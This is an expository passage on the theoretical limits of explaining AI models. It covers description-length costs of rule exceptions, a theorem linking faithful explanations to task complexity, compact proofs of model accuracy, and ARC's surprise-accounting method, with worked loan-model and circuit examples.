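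Rao then asks how long an explanation must be to keep the error below a chosen level. For smooth functions, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, the length grows exponentially with the number of features but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. A table that stores one output for each cell of a grid shows roughly why. If ten steps per feature are fine enough, the table has 1,000 cells for three features and 10²⁰ for 20 features. Doubling the number of steps makes the three-feature table only eight times larger. These growth rates apply to the hardest functions of this kind, and a function with a simple formula needs no grid.

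### What exceptions cost

A package can repair an imperfect rule by listing its exceptions. For the loan model, "approve if there is a guarantor" has one exception among eight rows, and naming that row takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The correct answer for that row takes no extra bits, because it is always the opposite of the rule's answer. The repaired rule is "approve if there is a guarantor, or if income is high and debt is low and there is no guarantor", which is a longer way of writing "(I and L) or G".

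Exceptions are much more expensive when they have no pattern. Suppose a model has 20 yes/no features, and a short rule is wrong on 1% of the N = 1,048,576 possible inputs, scattered at random. That makes k = 10,486 exceptions. Listing them one at a time, with 20 bits each, takes about 210,000 bits. A better code gives a number to every possible set of k exceptions and transmits only the number of the right set. Its length is the logarithm of the number of sets:

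log₂ (N choose k) ≈ N × H(p)

Here p = k/N is the error rate, and H is the entropy of a yes/no event with that probability:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the two terms are 0.0664 and 0.0144, so H(p) = 0.0808. Multiplying by N gives about 84,700 bits. That is as much data as 1,800 words of English, but in a form people can't read. The full table would be about twelve times longer, so the rule compresses the model's behaviour. But if the visible rule is 40 characters long, or 320 bits, it makes up less than half a percent of the package.

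| Inputs the rule gets wrong | Number of exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,049 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 10,486 | 85,000 |
| 10% | 104,858 | 492,000 |
| 50% | 524,288 | 1,049,000 |

Each extra feature doubles these numbers. With 30 features, listing the exceptions to a rule that is wrong on 1% of inputs takes about 87 million bits.

A cleverer rule can't avoid the bits needed to describe the exceptions. Suppose there were an exact program of only 40,000 bits. Another program could run it alongside the short rule and print every input on which they disagreed. Together, these programs would describe the exceptions in little more than 40,000 bits, which is impossible if the exceptions have no pattern.

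Exceptions that follow a pattern take few bits to describe. Suppose instead that the rule is wrong exactly when seven particular features have particular values, which happens on one input in 128, or 0.8%. Specifying which seven of the 20 features matter takes about 16 bits, and specifying their values takes seven more. Listing the same number of scattered exceptions would take about 69,000 bits. Fidelity is 99.2% in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the score whether the missing part of an explanation is short or long.

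The length also depends on which inputs the explanation must cover. If the bank only needs to account for last year's 10,000 distinct applications, and the reader already has them in a fixed order, listing 100 scattered exceptions takes about 800 bits. But this list wouldn't help next year's applicants.

### Explaining models that answer with probabilities

Language models and image generators can give different outputs for the same input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore describe a model by the probability Q(y|x) that it gives output y for input x. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities for any input, to any desired precision. By this definition, a completely faithful explanation must be runnable.

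They rejected a weaker requirement, that an explanation should merely identify a single model. A catalogue number would pass that test without revealing anything about what the model does. Their own definition still allows some explanations that nobody would want to read. The output column of the loan table, read as a binary number, is 87. A program that writes 87 in binary and looks up the right digit recovers all eight decisions, so "87" is completely faithful under that program. Readability is a separate condition, for which they assume only that people can't understand an explanation if it is too long.

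Their theorem compares the explanation with the outputs that the model ought to produce. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x, and let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. Then

−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on y, and it is small if the model assigns y a high probability. The constant c doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

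The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation can help compress the answer. Someone with the question x and the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible answer, then assign short code words to likely answers and long ones to unlikely answers, so that y needs about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code word together form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

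For example, suppose the shortest program for a good answer takes 10,000 bits, even with the question supplied, and the model gives that answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Ignoring c, the explanation must then be nearly 8,000 bits long, or about 1,100 characters of plain text. The inequality also holds on average over questions and answers, and from this Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all be true at once:

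- The task is complex, in the sense that C(y|x) is large on average.
- The model performs well, so that −log Q(y|x) is small on average.
- The explanation is short enough to understand.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The complexity has to come from something the model can learn. If the correct output is 1,000 random coin tosses, C(y|x) is about 1,000 bits. But the best model gives every sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term is also 1,000 bits and "every toss is fifty-fifty" is a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang also show that the complexity of the task's probability distribution would be the wrong measure. If a coin's bias is 0.5 plus a tiny decimal whose digits have no pattern, its distribution is very complex, but a model that treats the coin as fair would do almost as well as one that uses the exact bias.

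The theorem also excludes long explanations that are easy to understand because they are repetitive, like "01" written a million times. A one-line program could replace such an explanation, and the theorem rules out explanations that short.

The theorem is weaker than the list of four conditions suggests. A program can always produce an answer by storing it whole, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the answer, and neither is the required length of an explanation for one question. For a loan decision, which is a single bit, the theorem requires nothing. It requires more if we treat a thousand questions as one long input and ask for one explanation that covers them all. If their answers have nothing in common and each needs 8,000 bits, the explanation has to be about eight million bits long.

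The theorem assumes that the interpreter, the program that reads explanations, is chosen in advance, and c depends on that choice. If the interpreter is a language model with billions of weights, c could be minus several billion bits. A very short explanation would then satisfy the inequality, but much of the explanation would be inside the interpreter.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic task. They hypothesize that ordinary language tasks are complex enough for the conflict to arise, citing how poorly programs generated text before large language models appeared. They also ignore running time, so a short program counts as a short explanation even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Dowek, by contrast, ranks explanations by speed as well as brevity.

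They advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application. Where a simpler surrogate performs well enough to replace the model, they suggest using it and giving up some performance rather than faithfulness. They add that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete. Rao similarly argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capabilities, readable explanations and negligible error at once. This is probably right for general chatbots, but "always" goes too far, because a regulator could reasonably demand a complete and exact explanation of a loan model whose behaviour fits in one line.

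### Ways to keep an explanation short

All these limits apply to complete, exact explanations. Partial statements are exempt for the same reason they are exempt from Rudin's dilemma. If "a guarantor is enough on its own" is true of a model with 20 features, that short sentence gives 524,288 of the model's 1,048,576 decisions.

Allowing a few errors can also make an explanation much shorter. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* compares sufficient reasons that have no exceptions with ones that may be wrong in a small share of cases, and the exact ones are generally much longer. For example, suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor and at least five of 19 other favourable answers, and all combinations of answers are equally common. "You have a guarantor" is enough for approval in all but about 1% of cases, while a reason with no exceptions has to name the guarantor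 and five other favourable answers. To confirm that the longer reason has no exceptions, an auditor who knew nothing else about the model would have to try all 16,384 combinations of the remaining 14 answers.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the length of a model's behaviour into two parts:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

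The last term is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the model, such as the 85,000 bits of exceptions. They propose setting a limit on the error and looking for the least complex explanation within it, instead of minimising the total. The person using the explanation chooses the limit and the kind of error that counts. They also require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that component does. This excludes "a mathematical function", which is true of every component, and the two-check explanation of the loan network, whose checks correspond to no unit. They admit that the complexity of an explanation depends partly on who is reading it, so a count of bits can only approximate that complexity.

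Some tasks have a short, exact solution, but a network trained on one may not learn it. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards transformers for having a short description. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it. A trained network may instead follow the textbook algorithm with many exceptions, which make a complete explanation longer.

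Keeping the original model shortens the explanation most, because the explanation doesn't need to contain every correction if an auditor can query the model. Ten thousand random queries can show that the rule with 1% error is wrong on between about 0.8% and 1.2% of inputs. The auditor won't learn where all the exceptions are, but an applicant who wants to know whether the rule applies to them can have the bank run the model. A company debugging its own system can usually query the model, but an outside customer may be in the harder position that *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* describes.

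### Proofs about a model you have

If the model's weights are available, the length of a proof is another measure of an explanation. A proof that the guarantor rule matches the loan network on at least seven of the eight rows could go as follows:

1. With a guarantor, the output unit's total is at least 1, which exceeds 0.5. The network approves, as the rule predicts, so the rule is right on at least 50% of rows.
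2. With low income and no guarantor, I + L is at most 1, so the internal unit stays off and the network rejects. This raises the proven minimum to 75%.
3. With high income, high debt and no guarantor, I + L is again 1, so the network rejects. The minimum is now 87.5%.

Checking every row would take eight steps. The shorter proof works because it uses the structure of the network.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others, gives several proofs of a lower bound on the accuracy of a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the trade-off between the length of a proof and the bound it establishes. Testing every input gives the best possible bound but the longest proof.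 The shortest proof establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. In between, proofs that use more of the network's structure are shorter for the same bound, or establish a better bound at the same length. A short proof of a high bound is therefore evidence that somebody has understood why the network works.

ARC doubts that this will scale to large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts, even if most interactions are irrelevant to the result. These allowances add up, so the guaranteed accuracy falls further below the true accuracy as the proofs get shorter. It is also generally hard to prove that something has no structure.

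### Counting surprise

ARC's alternative is a "heuristic explanation", in which one assumes there is no structure beyond what has been pointed out, and revises the conclusion if more is found. For example, to estimate how often 0 appears among the digits of π, one treats the digits as random and guesses one in ten. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the same small transformer, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

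To compare such explanations, ARC measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has the explanation, and adds the surprise of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as hard to predict as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Saying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise per output falls to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits.

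| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so an OR of both always outputs TRUE. The third row of the table hardly improves on the second, although it contains most of what the final step needs. A search that kept only large improvements could easily stop too early.

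This example also shows that a limit based on outputs leaves out why the circuit produces them. The circuit's behaviour has almost no Kolmogorov complexity, since the program "return TRUE" reproduces all of it. As a stand-alone package, that program is complete, exact and about as short as possible, but it doesn't explain why the circuit always returns TRUE. The 23 bits give that reason, but only to someone who already has the circuit.

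In surprise accounting, an approximate explanation's errors add to its total bits even if it doesn't list them. Suppose the explanation of the model with 20 features is a short rule and the statement that each decision follows the rule with 99% probability. Each exception then carries log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits of surprise, and each ordinary case carries 0.0145 bits. Over all the inputs, these add up to 85,000 bits, the same as the list of exceptions.

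ARC hopes to find heuristic explanations of neural networks automatically, by adjusting the explanation's free parameters to minimise total surprise while the network trains. It had worked through only small cases when it described this method. For a network that has memorised facts, ARC regards a lookup table as a good enough explanation unless one based on how the network generalises has lower total surprise, in which case that explanation is better.
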